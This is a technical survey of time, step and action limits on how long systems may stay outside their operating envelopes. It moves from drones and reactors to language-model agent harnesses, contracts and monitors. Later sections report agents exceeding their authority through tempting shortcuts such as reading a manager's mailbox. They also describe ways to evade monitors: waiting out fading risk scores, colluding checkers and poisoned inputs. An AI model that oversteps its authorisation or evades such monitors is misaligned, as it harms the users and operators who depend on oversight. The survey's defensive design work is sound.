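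dr/dt ≥ −α(r)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer r comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. To evaluate this condition, the software simulates the recovery controller from the present state for T_b and computes how small changes in that state would affect the outcome.

No excursion lasts longer than T. The clock starts when the system leaves the target. If the system returns before T − T_b, the excursion is shorter than T. Otherwise the recovery controller takes over at T − T_b. The filter has kept r at or above zero until then, so the system is back inside the target T_b later, at most T after it left. The same argument applies to each later excursion.

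The argument requires r ≥ 0 everywhere in the target, so that a return is still possible when any excursion starts. This holds if the recovery controller keeps the system in the target once it is there. Without this property, r could be negative for a state from which the system returns early but has left again by T_b, because r depends on where the system is after exactly T_b.

The target set is usually smaller than the operating envelope, so the operator has to choose whether to start timing when the system leaves the target or when it leaves the envelope. With the first option, the agent may lose control while the system is still inside the envelope. The second gives the agent more freedom, but the guarantee then covers only runs that start in a state from which the recovery controller can reach the target within T_b, and some states inside the envelope may not qualify.

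The paper demonstrates the rule on a simulated racing drone that moves in a vertical plane and must fly through two gates. The drone finds its position using a forward-facing camera with a 30-degree field of view, and it must never go more than 6 seconds without seeing one of seven beacons. Each beacon has its own recovery controller, which brings the drone to a hover in front of that beacon. With T = 6 and T_b = 2.2 seconds, the racing controller can fly for up to 3.8 seconds without a beacon in view.

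The clock reached 3.8 seconds twice. Near one gate, the recovery controller made the drone climb and steadied it until a beacon came into view. Near the other, it made the drone descend to find a different beacon. The drone passed both gates and always saw a beacon again within 6 seconds. The test used a single simulated course with no wind, no detection delay and exact knowledge of the drone's state. It shows that the rule can work without stopping the drone from completing its task, but not how reliable the rule would be on a real drone.

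### Why a clock alone is not enough

Without the filter, the recovery would still start on time, but T_b might no longer be long enough. The vehicle from the first section, whose acceleration is at most one unit, crosses the edge of its corridor at speed 3 and needs 6 units of time to get back. If the operator permits excursions of up to 10 units, the agent stays in control for the first 4. If it accelerates outwards throughout that time, the vehicle is 20 units out at the handover and moving at speed 7. The recovery then takes 16.4 units instead of 6, and the excursion lasts 20.4, more than twice the limit.

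A filter would permit only actions that keep the vehicle's return time at 6 or less. The agent would have to brake at half strength or more at the exit, but could brake more gently as the vehicle slowed. If the agent always braked as gently as the filter allowed, the vehicle would be 8.8 units out after 4 units of time and still moving outwards at speed 1.5. The recovery controller would then bring it back exactly when the clock reached 10.

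On the way, the vehicle would get as far as 9.9 units from its corridor. It would just miss a building 10 units out, but it would hit one 9 units out while still on schedule. The operator therefore also has to set the filter to limit how far the vehicle can get from the corridor.

The clock in the paper also starts at the exact moment of exit. With a detection delay D and a switching time S, the agent can keep control after the alarm for at most

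T − T_b − D − S.

If the racing drone's software took half a second to detect that no beacon was in view, the racing controller would have 3.3 seconds left instead of 3.8. If the time left is negative, even an immediate handover is too late, and the recovery has to begin before the system leaves its envelope.

The filter must also work during the delay. If an outdated map causes the delay and the filter uses it too, the filter only ensures that the drone can return to the old corridor. The delivery drone's T_b is also uncertain in wind, so the operator has to use a time that the return is unlikely to exceed.

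### Switching on the state instead of the clock

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* presents a switching test without a clock. Engineers choose a path for the recovery controller to follow and prove that the controller pulls the system towards it from anywhere within a surrounding tube. Let L be the distance from the path, in a measure that combines errors in position, speed and so on. At time t after the switch,

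L(t) ≤ e^(−γt) L(0)

where γ is the certified rate of decay. A disturbance that pushes the system outwards at a rate of up to w can add at most w/γ to this bound. The system stays in the tube as long as w is at most γ times the tube's radius.

During operation, the software predicts where the agent will take the system and when that path will first leave the tube. It can switch to recovery at any time up to that moment. An optimisation picks a time when recovery would help most and the handover would be smooth, but a poor choice does not affect the safety guarantee. The software also compares the measured state with the tube at every update, in case the prediction was wrong.

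This test does not limit the time outside an operating envelope. If the envelope is the tube itself, the switch takes place before any exit, so there is no excursion. If the envelope is smaller than the tube, the agent can stay in the space between them indefinitely. An operator can prevent this by adding a clock, because the decay rate provides the missing T_b. If the tube has radius R and the envelope contains every state within a distance ρ of the path, the recovery takes at most

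ln(R/ρ)/γ.

In the paper's simulated quadrotor flights, γ is 0.14 per second. Getting from the edge of the tube to half its radius can therefore take about 5 seconds, and getting to a tenth of its radius can take about 16 seconds.

The simulation consisted of 20 drone flights past an obstacle of uncertain size. The agent planned its route as if the obstacle had a radius of 30 cm, but the obstacle extended 66 to 80 cm from its centre along each axis. With the switching test, the drone reached its goal in all 20 flights, in 5.2 seconds on average. A filter that used the same recovery controller also succeeded every time but took 6.7 seconds, because it kept adjusting the agent's commands. The smallest clearance from the obstacle was about 15 cm with the switching test, compared with 23 cm with the filter.

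In seven of the flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there still worked. The gusts were stronger than the theorem allows for, so these successes are experimental evidence and the proof doesn't cover them. With a third method, the drone hit the obstacle in all 20 flights. That method was set up to avoid only the 30 cm version, so its failure is weak evidence against filters in general.

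Another test used a full-size racing car in the rain, at up to 20 m per second. The agent followed an aggressive line around the track, and the recovery controller followed a cautious one. The tube allowed up to 1.41 m of sideways error from the cautious line, and the software used a handover time of half a second. The software acted on a predicted violation only if successive predictions agreed, which reduces false alarms but delays detection. In one case, it predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds after the prediction, which left 0.93 seconds to spare.

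The car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes, and the largest error after a recovery was smaller than the smallest error before one. The proof covers only a single switch to the recovery controller. Between recoveries the car returned to the aggressive line, and the paper leaves a certified condition for that return to future work. An operator who expects repeated excursions needs this condition, because without it the recovery controller could hand back control just as the car is about to leave the tube again.

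### A complete limit for the delivery drone

None of the delivery drone's tasks require it to leave the envelope, so the company hands control to the recovery controller as soon as the monitor detects an exit. The excursion limit then has to be long enough to cover the detection delay plus the time that nearly all successful recoveries take.

If V is the value of the supermartingale at handover, the simplified exponential bound from the section on expected return times guarantees that at most 1% of returns take longer than 83 + 4V seconds. In the earlier case of the closed corridor, V is 16, so the return takes longer than 147 seconds with probability at most 1%. Adding the detection delay of 6 seconds gives a limit of 153 seconds. After an ordinary exit, V is at most 8 and the same calculation gives 121 seconds, but a single limit for all exits has to cover the worst one the company expects.

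Hoeffding's inequality gave only 95 seconds for the same case under the same assumptions. The company can use both figures, alerting a remote pilot at 95 seconds and ending the recovery at 153. If the assumptions hold, at most 1% of excursions reach the alert, and about 1 in 75,000 reach the limit. The longer limit also tolerates some model error. If the controller gained an average of only 0.36 m per second instead of 0.5, the share of excursions exceeding 153 seconds would still be at most 1%. But a drone that will never return stays in the air 58 seconds longer than it would with a 95-second limit.

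If the 1% bound holds, the expected number of excursions beyond the limit is at most 0.5 in 50. This figure doesn't require the excursions to be independent, because expected values add either way. It does require the bound to hold at every exit, which it would not if the monitor sometimes took 8 seconds or a worn motor weakened the controller. If the bound holds and excursions are independent, the probability of three or more late returns in 50 is less than 1.5%. Three late returns would therefore be a good reason to ground the drones and look for the cause.

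Giving the delivery software time to return by itself would make the limit much longer. Each extra second would add 5 seconds to the limit, 1 for the second itself and 4 because the drone could fly another metre outwards, which raises V. Ten extra seconds would therefore raise the limit from 153 to 203 seconds. A filter that kept V at 16 or below would reduce the increase to ten seconds, but no filter can guarantee this in gusts.

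#### Depth

The assumptions behind the time limit also bound how far out the drone is likely to drift. Suppose that each second the wind moves the drone 1 m inwards with probability 3/4 and 1 m outwards with probability 1/4. After one second, the average of 3^V is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(3) = 1 times its present value. No other wind with the same average progress and the same limit on each step gives a higher average, so 3^V is a supermartingale. The probability that the drone ever gets k metres farther out than it was at handover is therefore at most 1/3^k.

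From 15 m out, the drone reaches 20 m with probability at most 1/243, or 0.4%. The company can therefore set a depth limit of 20 m without interrupting many recoveries that would have succeeded. Together, the two limits interrupt at most 1.4% of recoveries, or an average of 0.7 in every 50.

The depth limit must also allow for how far the drone travels before the backstop stops it. If the monitor takes 6 seconds to detect that the drone has passed 20 m, and the backstop takes another 4 seconds to stop it, the drone can get 30 m from the corridor, so anything it could hit must be at least that far from the corridor.

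#### Resetting the clock

If every brief return reset the clock, as in *Filtering for Liveness*, the drone could stay outside almost all the time without reaching the limit. The company can instead pause the clock when the drone comes back and reset it only after 60 continuous seconds inside. Two 100-second excursions ten seconds apart then add up to 200 seconds and exceed the limit.

A drone that alternated between 153 seconds outside the envelope and 60 inside would still spend 72% of its time outside. The company therefore also limits the total time outside to 300 seconds in any hour. With a 6-second detection delay, the mean time outside after an ordinary exit is at most 22 seconds, so the limit allows about 13 exits of that length. An agent that reaches the limit probably leaves the envelope too often, even if every recovery succeeds.

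| Event | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Exit detected | Clock starts at 6 s to allow for the delay | Recovery controller flies the drone back |
| Alert | 95 s outside | Remote pilot checks the drone and chooses a landing site |
| Excursion limit | 153 s outside | Separate landing system lands the drone |
| Depth limit | 20 m from the corridor | Backstop stops the drone and deploys a parachute |
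| Lasting return | 60 s inside without a break | Clock resets to zero |
| Budget used up | 300 s outside in any hour | Drone returns to the depot and the company suspends the agent |

### When the limit expires

When the clock reaches 153 seconds, the recovery controller has had 147 seconds to bring the drone back and has not done so. The next action should therefore not rely on that controller or on any sensor that may have given it wrong readings. The action also has to work from every state in which the clock could run out. If the plan is to land, the company needs a clear landing site within reach of every point up to 20 m outside the corridor.

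The action itself takes time, so if landing takes 40 seconds, the drone can be in the air outside its corridor for 193 seconds. If other aircraft can keep clear for only 180 seconds, the landing has to begin at 140 seconds. This applies the clock rule to the landing instead of the recovery.

After landing, the drone is still outside its corridor, so the excursion has not strictly ended, but more time outside now does little harm. The landing system should keep the drone on the ground until someone has found out why the recovery failed, because the same agent and recovery controller might otherwise repeat the excursion after take-off.

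If the action depends on a person, that person needs a deadline too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) requires such a deadline for AI agents in high-risk work. When a mandatory review misses its deadline, or no qualified reviewer is available, the software must defer or stop the agent's action, and may never treat silence as approval. For the drone, this means the landing begins at 153 seconds whether or not the remote pilot has responded to the alert.

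### Time limits in nuclear plants and cars

US nuclear plants routinely use limits of this kind. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, a plant that does not meet one of the limiting conditions in its licence must shut down its reactor or follow the remedial actions in its technical specifications until it meets the condition again. Each action has a completion time. Under NUREG-1431, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a plant that loses one of its two emergency core cooling trains has 72 hours to restore it. If the plant misses that deadline, it must bring the reactor to hot standby within the next 6 hours.

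The permitted time depends on how serious the failure is. If the remaining equipment cannot deliver the cooling flow of one full train, the 72-hour limit no longer applies and the operators have one hour to start preparing for a shutdown. The drone has separate limits for time and depth for the same reason.

Completion times generally run from when a problem is discovered, not from when it occurs. If a pump failed unnoticed two weeks ago, operators still have the full 72 hours once they find it, so the specifications also require regular tests to limit how long a failure can stay hidden. The drone's clock is stricter because it starts with the longest expected detection delay already counted. This works only if the company has a reliable limit on that delay.

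ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases the time limit on the hazard. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and react within that interval. The standard does not prescribe a fixed value, so developers have to determine the interval for each hazard.

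The time available for detection can be much shorter than the time it takes to reach the hazard. If the vehicle from the earlier example leaves its corridor at speed 3 and keeps accelerating, it reaches a building 10 units out after 2.4 units of time. To stop before the building, it has to start braking within the first 0.8.

The drone's 153-second limit, by contrast, is based on how long recoveries take. A recovery that runs longer has probably failed, but the limit does not measure how long the airspace around the corridor stays safe. The company has to work out that time separately and check that the drone could finish landing within it. If it could not, the company needs faster detection, a stronger recovery controller or a corridor with more open space around it, because a better statistical bound would not help.

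### Requirements for AI agents

Current proposals for AI agents mostly specify what should happen when an agent breaks a limit and include little about how long a violation may last. Tuan and Sanyal's definition permits no violation. Tuan and Sanyal test the agent before deployment and issue a certificate with one of three verdicts: approved, conditional or rejected. The certificate helps an operator decide whether to deploy the agent, but the definition does not distinguish a run that left the envelope for one step from a run that never returned.

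Zabolotnii proposes a runtime contract in which an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check. A check that fails or returns no answer blocks the action, however good the agent's other scores are. The software can then retry the step, switch to another component, ask a person, defer the action or stop. For example, an agent that prepares a medication order from an outdated medication list must refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval before it can place the order.

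The contract also gives each candidate action a retry budget. Once the agent has used it up, the software can only ask a person, defer or stop. This is close to an excursion limit counted in attempts. The contract also requires a deadline for the reviewer's response, but lets the operator choose its length. Neither the retry budget nor the deadline limits how long an agent may remain outside its envelope, because the contract assumes that the checks block a violating action before it happens.

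Zabolotnii's own tests show how far that assumption can fail. In 174 constructed cases of coding-agent failures, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, the same rule matched the mandatory checks in every case. Zabolotnii then used 124 new cases, written by another company's language model without access to the checks. The mandatory checks let through 35 of the 79 failures in this set because none of them covered the problem. In those 35 cases, a time limit would never have started.

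Public rules focus on the ability to intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, but does not specify how soon they must do so. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a series of responses, from slowing an agent's tool calls to cutting off sensitive resources and finally shutting it down permanently. An operator could turn this series into an excursion limit by deciding how long each response has to work before the next one begins. However, the customer-service agent can issue twenty refunds in the time the drone needs to turn round, so seconds would be a poor unit for many of these agents.

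## Language-model agents and recovery windows counted in steps

Limiting the customer-service agent's excursions to three steps (messages or tool calls), rather than a number of seconds, also caps how much the agent can do outside its envelope, however fast it works. But the count stops while the agent waits. If the agent saves a wrong delivery address and the customer takes two days to reply, no steps pass, but the warehouse can still send the parcel to that address. Where other people or programs use the same records, the operator also needs a limit in hours.

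### An envelope of actions and records

An operator can write the agent's envelope as a list of predicates, statements that are each true or false of a given action or record. The agent is inside the envelope when all of them are true.

| Predicate | What the monitor has to read |
|---|---|
| Each refund is at most 50 dollars | The tool call |
| Refunds on one order total at most 50 dollars | The tool call and the payment records |
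| The agent opens only the records of the customer in the conversation | The tool call and the customer's number |
| Every refund has a written reason | The order record |
| Replies are polite | The message |

A simple program can check the first four, but politeness needs a person or another language model to judge it.

Limits often change faster than the agent's task. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes putting limits that change often, or that several contracts share, into a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number. The version matters when investigators reconstruct an excursion, because a refund of 45 dollars may have been permitted on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday.

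*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates the agent's duties from what its surroundings must supply. In its refund example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the service wrongly reports a limit of 500 dollars and the agent refunds 300, the agent has met its obligation, but the payment is still outside the envelope. The step count should therefore start when a predicate fails, even if the agent is not at fault.

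### A recovery window of k steps

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides the predicates into hard and soft constraints. A single violation of a hard constraint, such as a spending limit or a ban on revealing personal data, breaches the contract. The agent may violate a soft constraint, such as a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t. Over a session of T steps, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if two conditions hold:

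P(C_hard(t) = 1 for every t) ≥ p

P(whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ) ≥ p

The agent keeps every hard constraint throughout the session with probability at least p. There is also a probability of at least p that whenever the agent breaks more than a share δ of the soft constraints, it returns to that tolerance within k steps. The soft condition is a quantile bound on the longest excursion in a session, where an excursion is a period when C_soft is below 1 − δ. Since p applies to each condition separately, p = 0.99 allows up to 2% of sessions to fail at least one of them.

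Suppose the customer-service agent has five soft constraints, δ is 0.2 and k is 3. The agent may break one constraint at a time, but if it breaks two or more, it has to repair the breach.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft constraints broken | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

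The breach that starts at step 2 ends at step 5, its deadline. The agent starts a new breach at step 6 and repairs it at step 9, again at the deadline. This session meets the soft condition even though the agent was in breach for six of its nine steps. An agent that repeated the pattern forever would spend three quarters of its time in breach and never miss a deadline. In general, the definition allows an agent to spend k/(k + 1) of its time in breach, so it needs the same addition as the drone's limit, either a minimum stay inside the envelope or a cap on total time outside it.

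The soft score depends only on how many constraints are broken. With δ = 0.2, the agent could omit the reason for every refund in the session without being in breach, as long as it kept the other four constraints. Setting δ to zero prevents this. The condition is stricter at the end of the session, where a breach still open at step T fails it even if the breach began at that step.

Bhardwaj believes this is the first definition of contract satisfaction to include a recovery window, though Chen and colleagues' resilience formula had already set a recovery deadline in temporal logic in 2022. Later papers give p, δ and k different meanings. *AgentAssay* (2026) requires the share of satisfactory results over k consecutive observations to exceed p and a drift score to stay below δ. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues,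 2026) describes 1 − δ as a confidence level and k as a window length. Neither version contains a deadline for recovery. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) repeats the original definition and corrects another common misstatement, that the soft score may never fall below 1 − δ. An operator who receives a certificate with k = 3 should ask which definition it uses.

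### Where k comes from

In Bhardwaj's framework, whoever writes the contract chooses k. Bhardwaj gives k = 3 as an example for a financial adviser but doesn't derive it from the behaviour of any model.

Bhardwaj does prove a result about recovery, but it takes the probability of recovering in time as given. Suppose the agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of other steps, and recovers from each violation within the window with probability r. The probability that it recovers from every violation in T steps is then at least

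1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, this lower bound is 95%, whereas the probability of no violation is about 37%. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns an exponential decay in compliance into a linear one, but it is the bound that decays linearly. If recoveries are also independent, the exact probability is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T, which still decays exponentially, though more slowly. With the same q and r, it is below 1% over 10,000 steps.

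Another theorem concerns behavioural drift, the agent's gradual departure from its reference behaviour. In Bhardwaj's model, a drift score D rises at a constant rate α, enforcement pulls it back at a rate γD, and random noise moves it in both directions. The long-run mean of D is α/γ, but this average does not limit how long any particular breach can last.

The measurements also fit the model only loosely. For GPT-5.2, the score stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns and rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. The model predicts the opposite pattern, in which a score that starts below its long-run mean rises quickly at first and then levels off. The 12-turn sessions were too short to show whether the score would have levelled off later.

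#### The recovery experiments

The experiments used a financial adviser with 12 constraints, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every reply. When a reply broke a soft constraint, the software told the adviser which one and asked for a new reply, at most once per turn. The table gives the share of successful recoveries in two experiments, each with 30 sessions per model under the full contract.

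| Model | Recovery in 6-turn sessions | Recovery in 12-turn sessions | Soft violations per 12-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 50% | 9.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 17% | 19.3 |

These success rates do not measure k because they do not include the number of steps each recovery took. The meaning of a 100% rate is also unclear. Bhardwaj reports 100% even for sessions without any soft constraints or recovery procedure, where there was nothing to repair. GPT-5.2 averaged more than one soft violation per turn in the longer sessions despite its 100% recovery rate.

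Removing the recovery procedure left the average number of soft violations per session unchanged for all four models (6.07 for GPT-5.2 and 6.83 for Mistral Large 3, for example), which raises further doubts. Bhardwaj says the software scores compliance before any recovery, which could explain why re-prompting made no difference. But scores taken before a repair cannot show whether the repair worked. Bhardwaj also reports that the sessions with and without recovery were independent, and such exact agreement would be surprising if they were.

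Operators should not assume that the software repairs anything by default. Unless the operator supplies a recovery procedure, Bhardwaj's library only reports the violation.

An operator could instead estimate k from the longest breach in each recorded session, as it can estimate a limit for the drone from the longest excursion in each flight. The operator may need new recordings whenever the company changes the prompt or the model.

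### Is there a ranking supermartingale?

To prove a bound instead of measuring one, the operator needs a ranking supermartingale V, which is easy to find if a fixed procedure does the recovery. Suppose the agent has saved wrong addresses in three order records. The monitor suspends the agent, and a script tries to restore one record per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.8, whatever happened before. If V is the number of wrong records, then ε = 0.8 and the mean recovery time is at most 3/0.8 = 3.75 steps. The proof works because the language model takes no part in the recovery.

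If the language model has to correct itself, V can be 1 during a breach and 0 otherwise. The decrease margin ε is then the lowest probability, over all possible histories, that the next step repairs the breach. If ε were at least 50%, the mean recovery time would be at most two steps, and the chance of missing a three-step deadline would be at most one in eight.

Llama's 50% recovery rate is not evidence for such a margin, because the rate would be the same whether each attempt had an even chance of working or attempts always worked in half of the conversations and never in the others. In the second case, ε is zero and the mean recovery time is infinite, as for the drone whose progress the wind cancels on some days.

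In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study the software, which they call a harness, that accepts, changes or blocks a model's proposed actions. They treat staying safe and making progress as separate obligations, because a harness can keep an agent safe indefinitely by stalling it. A policy counts as sustained only if it also reaches its goal, either within a worst-case limit or in a finite expected time under stated random conditions. An average decrease would give a finite expected time by the same proof as for the drone. But someone first has to justify that decrease for the actual model and harness, which is hard for several reasons.

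#### No compact state

The drone's position is most of what we need to predict its return. For a language-model agent, we need the conversation so far as well as the records, because both affect what the model proposes next.

Suppose a refund request times out and the agent proposes to send it again. If the original payment failed, the harness must allow the new request, because the company must pay approved refunds by the end of the day. If the payment went through but the confirmation was lost, the harness must block the new one. The order record looks the same in both cases until the accounts update overnight. A harness that checks only this record and the proposal cannot be right in both cases, but one that also keeps the payment service's messages may be able to tell them apart.

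Zhong and Zhu prove a general version of this. A memoryless harness can keep the system within a region only if, for every combination of observation and proposal, a single response is safe in every situation consistent with that combination. If engineers simplify their model by discarding the history, they merge situations that need different responses. The region they can certify may then shrink, even though the simplified model still includes every proposal the agent could make. In an extreme example with two possible histories and two possible proposals, they can certify no region at all. A proposal can also enlarge the region by revealing which situation the agent is in.

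V may therefore have to depend on the whole conversation, and ε has to hold for every possible conversation. The grid method for neural certificates already becomes impractical with six state variables.

#### Changing contexts and models

Each step also adds text to the model's context, so a corrective prompt that works at turn 3 may fail at turn 40. The lower recovery rates in Bhardwaj's longer sessions could be an example, if the rates are reliable. A customer can also write text meant to keep the agent outside its envelope, so an average over ordinary conversations does not give a margin that holds for every customer.

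Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their reliability certificates do not carry over to a new model version or a different mix of tasks. Engineers can calculate how much a small change in the drone's policy reduces the margin, but no comparable calculation exists for an update to a language model, so the operator would have to repeat the tests on the new version.

Bensalem and colleagues list two related open problems: how to estimate bounds from traces that are not independent and identically distributed, and how to weaken a guarantee gradually as conditions drift after deployment. They also propose limiting how long an agent may run before a checkpoint, which makes a worst-case bound possible without a ranking function. Suppose separate software checks the agent at least every H steps and detects every breach still open at that point. If it then suspends the agent and repairs the breach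 in at most R steps, no breach lasts longer than H + R steps. With H = 10 and R = 3, the limit is 13 steps. This bound does not depend on how the language model behaves, but it assumes that every breach can be repaired.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent refunds 5,000 dollars and the customer withdraws the money. If the envelope limits each refund to 50 dollars, the agent returns to the envelope with its next permitted action, so the excursion lasts one step. If the envelope limits the total refunded on each order, the payment records stay outside it and the excursion never ends. The wording of the predicate changes the return time from one step to infinity, but the company loses the same amount either way.

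A write is an operation that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment or an edit to a record. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines a write as irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that restores the previous state using only the information it then has.

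Whether an agent can reverse an action depends on its tools and records. If the agent overwrites an address without keeping the old one, it cannot reverse the change, even if an employee could restore the address from a backup. An operator can make some actions reversible by saving the old value before every edit, or by holding payments for an hour before they leave the company. A recovery window is useful only while reversal is still possible, so a payment held for an hour needs a monitor that detects errors within that hour.

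El Hamraoui and colleagues match the recovery to what the agent did while it was off task:

- If it only read data because of a passing mistake, the software can roll the message history back to before the mistake and run the agent again.
- If it only read data but the cause is still there, such as a poisoned document in a mailbox, the agent also needs a warning, or it will make the same mistake again.
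- If it wrote anything, rolling back the messages does not undo the change. Software has to reverse each write that can be reversed, and a person has to take over if even one cannot.

Their system implements only part of this. Another detector supplies a suspected point of failure, and a small language model works backwards from there through the agent's steps. It classifies each step as on or off task and lists the writes. The system permits a rollback only if all the off-task steps were reads. If it finds any write, it hands over to a person. Automatic reversal remains future work.

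The backward search stops only after several on-task steps in a row, because one on-task step is weak evidence that the agent was behaving normally. El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing an attacker's goal can briefly look normal, for example when that goal and the real task need the same data. With a recovery window of three steps, a single normal-looking step after every three hostile ones would count as a recovery each time. Their method nevertheless assumes that once the agent goes off task, every later step is also off task.

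The definition of an irreversible operation also covers only writes. If the agent reads another customer's medical note, nothing in the database changes, so a rollback counts as sufficient. But the agent may already have repeated the note to the wrong customer, or the provider of the language model may have kept a copy.

For actions like these, preventing a breach is safer than setting a deadline for repairing it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has software admit a tool call only if it comes with a proof that the call keeps the contract. Under the paper's assumptions, its theorem guarantees compliance at every instant after the contract starts, whatever calls and proofs the agent proposes. Those assumptions include models that cover every state the system can reach, including through outside interactions. If an employee changes an order in a way the models leave out, the guarantee no longer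 applies.

### Bounding actions instead of time

When prevention is incomplete, the operator can limit the number of harmful actions instead of the time outside the envelope. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run unattended in a loop, looking for work, doing it and checking the result. It counts irreversible tool calls that succeeded without the operator's authorisation.

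Their software, LoopHarness, uses fixed rules to recognise some of these calls. It checks whether the call had a valid permission token, stayed within the permitted scope, came from a source entitled to request it, and was covered by the task's contract. The rules detect an unauthorised call only if it fails at least one of these checks. For example, if the company never refunds gift cards but nobody wrote this into the contract, the rules would accept such a refund.

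For visible calls, the operator sets a budget B, and the software stops the agent once the count reaches it. Suppose the software checks the count after every batch of at most m actions. When the last batch starts, the count is at most B − 1, and the batch can add at most m. The total is therefore at most

B + m − 1.

With B = 3 and m = 5, the agent can make at most seven visible unauthorised calls, however long it runs. If the software checks after every action, the limit is three. The count doesn't use a language model, so the limit holds even if the model that reviews the agent's work colludes with the agent.

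The bound has three main requirements. Every irreversible action must pass through the software, so an agent that can also make payments through a web browser is not covered. An attacker must not be able to change the software or forge the cryptographic key that protects the count. Finally, the count must never reset to zero while the agent is running. LoopHarness keeps the count for a whole session, but a company that opens a new session for each of 1,000 customers could still have up to 7,000 visible unauthorised calls. The company would need one count shared by all sessions.

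For invisible calls, Wu and colleagues rely on a checker that judges each round of work and has at least a probability δ_M of detecting an unauthorised action. This δ_M has nothing to do with the tolerance δ in a behavioural contract. If a batch containing such actions escapes detection with probability at most 1 − δ_M each time, the mean number of these batches up to and including the one detected is at most 1/δ_M. Each contains at most m actions, so the expected number of invisible unauthorised calls is at most

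m/δ_M.

With m = 5 and δ_M = 0.2, this is 25. Unlike the limit on visible calls, it is an average, so a single run can exceed it. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run reaches 250 or more is at most 10%.

The detection probability also has to hold regardless of what happened earlier, as with the decrease margin of a supermartingale. If the checker can never detect a forbidden gift-card refund, δ_M is zero for those refunds and there is no bound. Such blind spots are more likely when the checker and the agent use the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but using one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The study measured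 joint task failures rather than missed detections, but its results are a good reason to build the checker on a different model.

A limit on the number of actions, like a limit on steps, needs a separate cap on the size of each action. If the payment software rejects refunds above $50, seven visible refunds cost at most $350, and 25 invisible ones cost at most $1,250.

#### Why the count must not fade

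Many safeguards reset with each task. Wu and colleagues calculate that a defence that stops 95% of attacks on one task is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 tasks, if failures are independent. An attacker can also spread an attack over several tasks so that none looks dangerous by itself.

An attacker can wait out a risk score that carries over but fades with time. Suppose the software blocks sensitive actions while the score is above 0.4, and the score falls by 10% per round. After an incident raises the score to 0.8, the attacker needs to wait only seven rounds for the block to lift, no matter how long the agent has been running. In LoopHarness, the score stops fading once the agent's work has broken one of the fixed rules.

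Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness against attacks that work through the agent's memory, work queue and other channels outside a single task. The attacks succeeded in 88.4–97.6% of cases against the other defences and 0.1% against LoopHarness, and the agent still completed 96.9% of its target tasks when there was no attack. The attacks exploited a weakness in the design of the other defences, so the difference would probably be smaller for attacks within a single task.

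### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents also leave their envelopes when nobody attacks them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks that an agent can complete within its authority, each with a tempting shortcut that exceeds it. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all the information it needs in the contact record but could also search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

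The study tested 13 models and recorded 25,207 runs. In the main test, a run counted as drift if the agent made any unauthorised tool call on a prepared list.

| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen (five models) | 90–93% | 43–61% |
| Mistral (three models) | 81–83% | 24–32% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71% | 39% |
| Llama (three models) | 27–63% | 3–17% |

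The models that completed the most tasks also exceeded their authority most often. The Llama models' low rates may reflect inactivity rather than caution, because an agent that does little has fewer chances to break a rule. Most of the violations were avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without a violation. However, a manual check of 20 tasks found that only 70% could be completed within the rules, so some tasks may have pushed agents into a violation.

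Cao and colleagues placed a temptation in every task and call the benchmark a stress test, so these rates do not measure how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. An operator can use the benchmark to compare models, but needs its own logs to estimate the number of excursions per month.

The results also give little information about how long an excursion lasts. Cao and colleagues call drift persistent because it recurs when they repeat the runs, with each model's overall rate varying by less than two percentage points. By this definition, an agent that opens one forbidden record in every run and then behaves correctly would show highly persistent drift, though each excursion lasts a single step. An agent that exceeds its authority in only one run out of ten, but for 40 steps each time, would seem less persistent.

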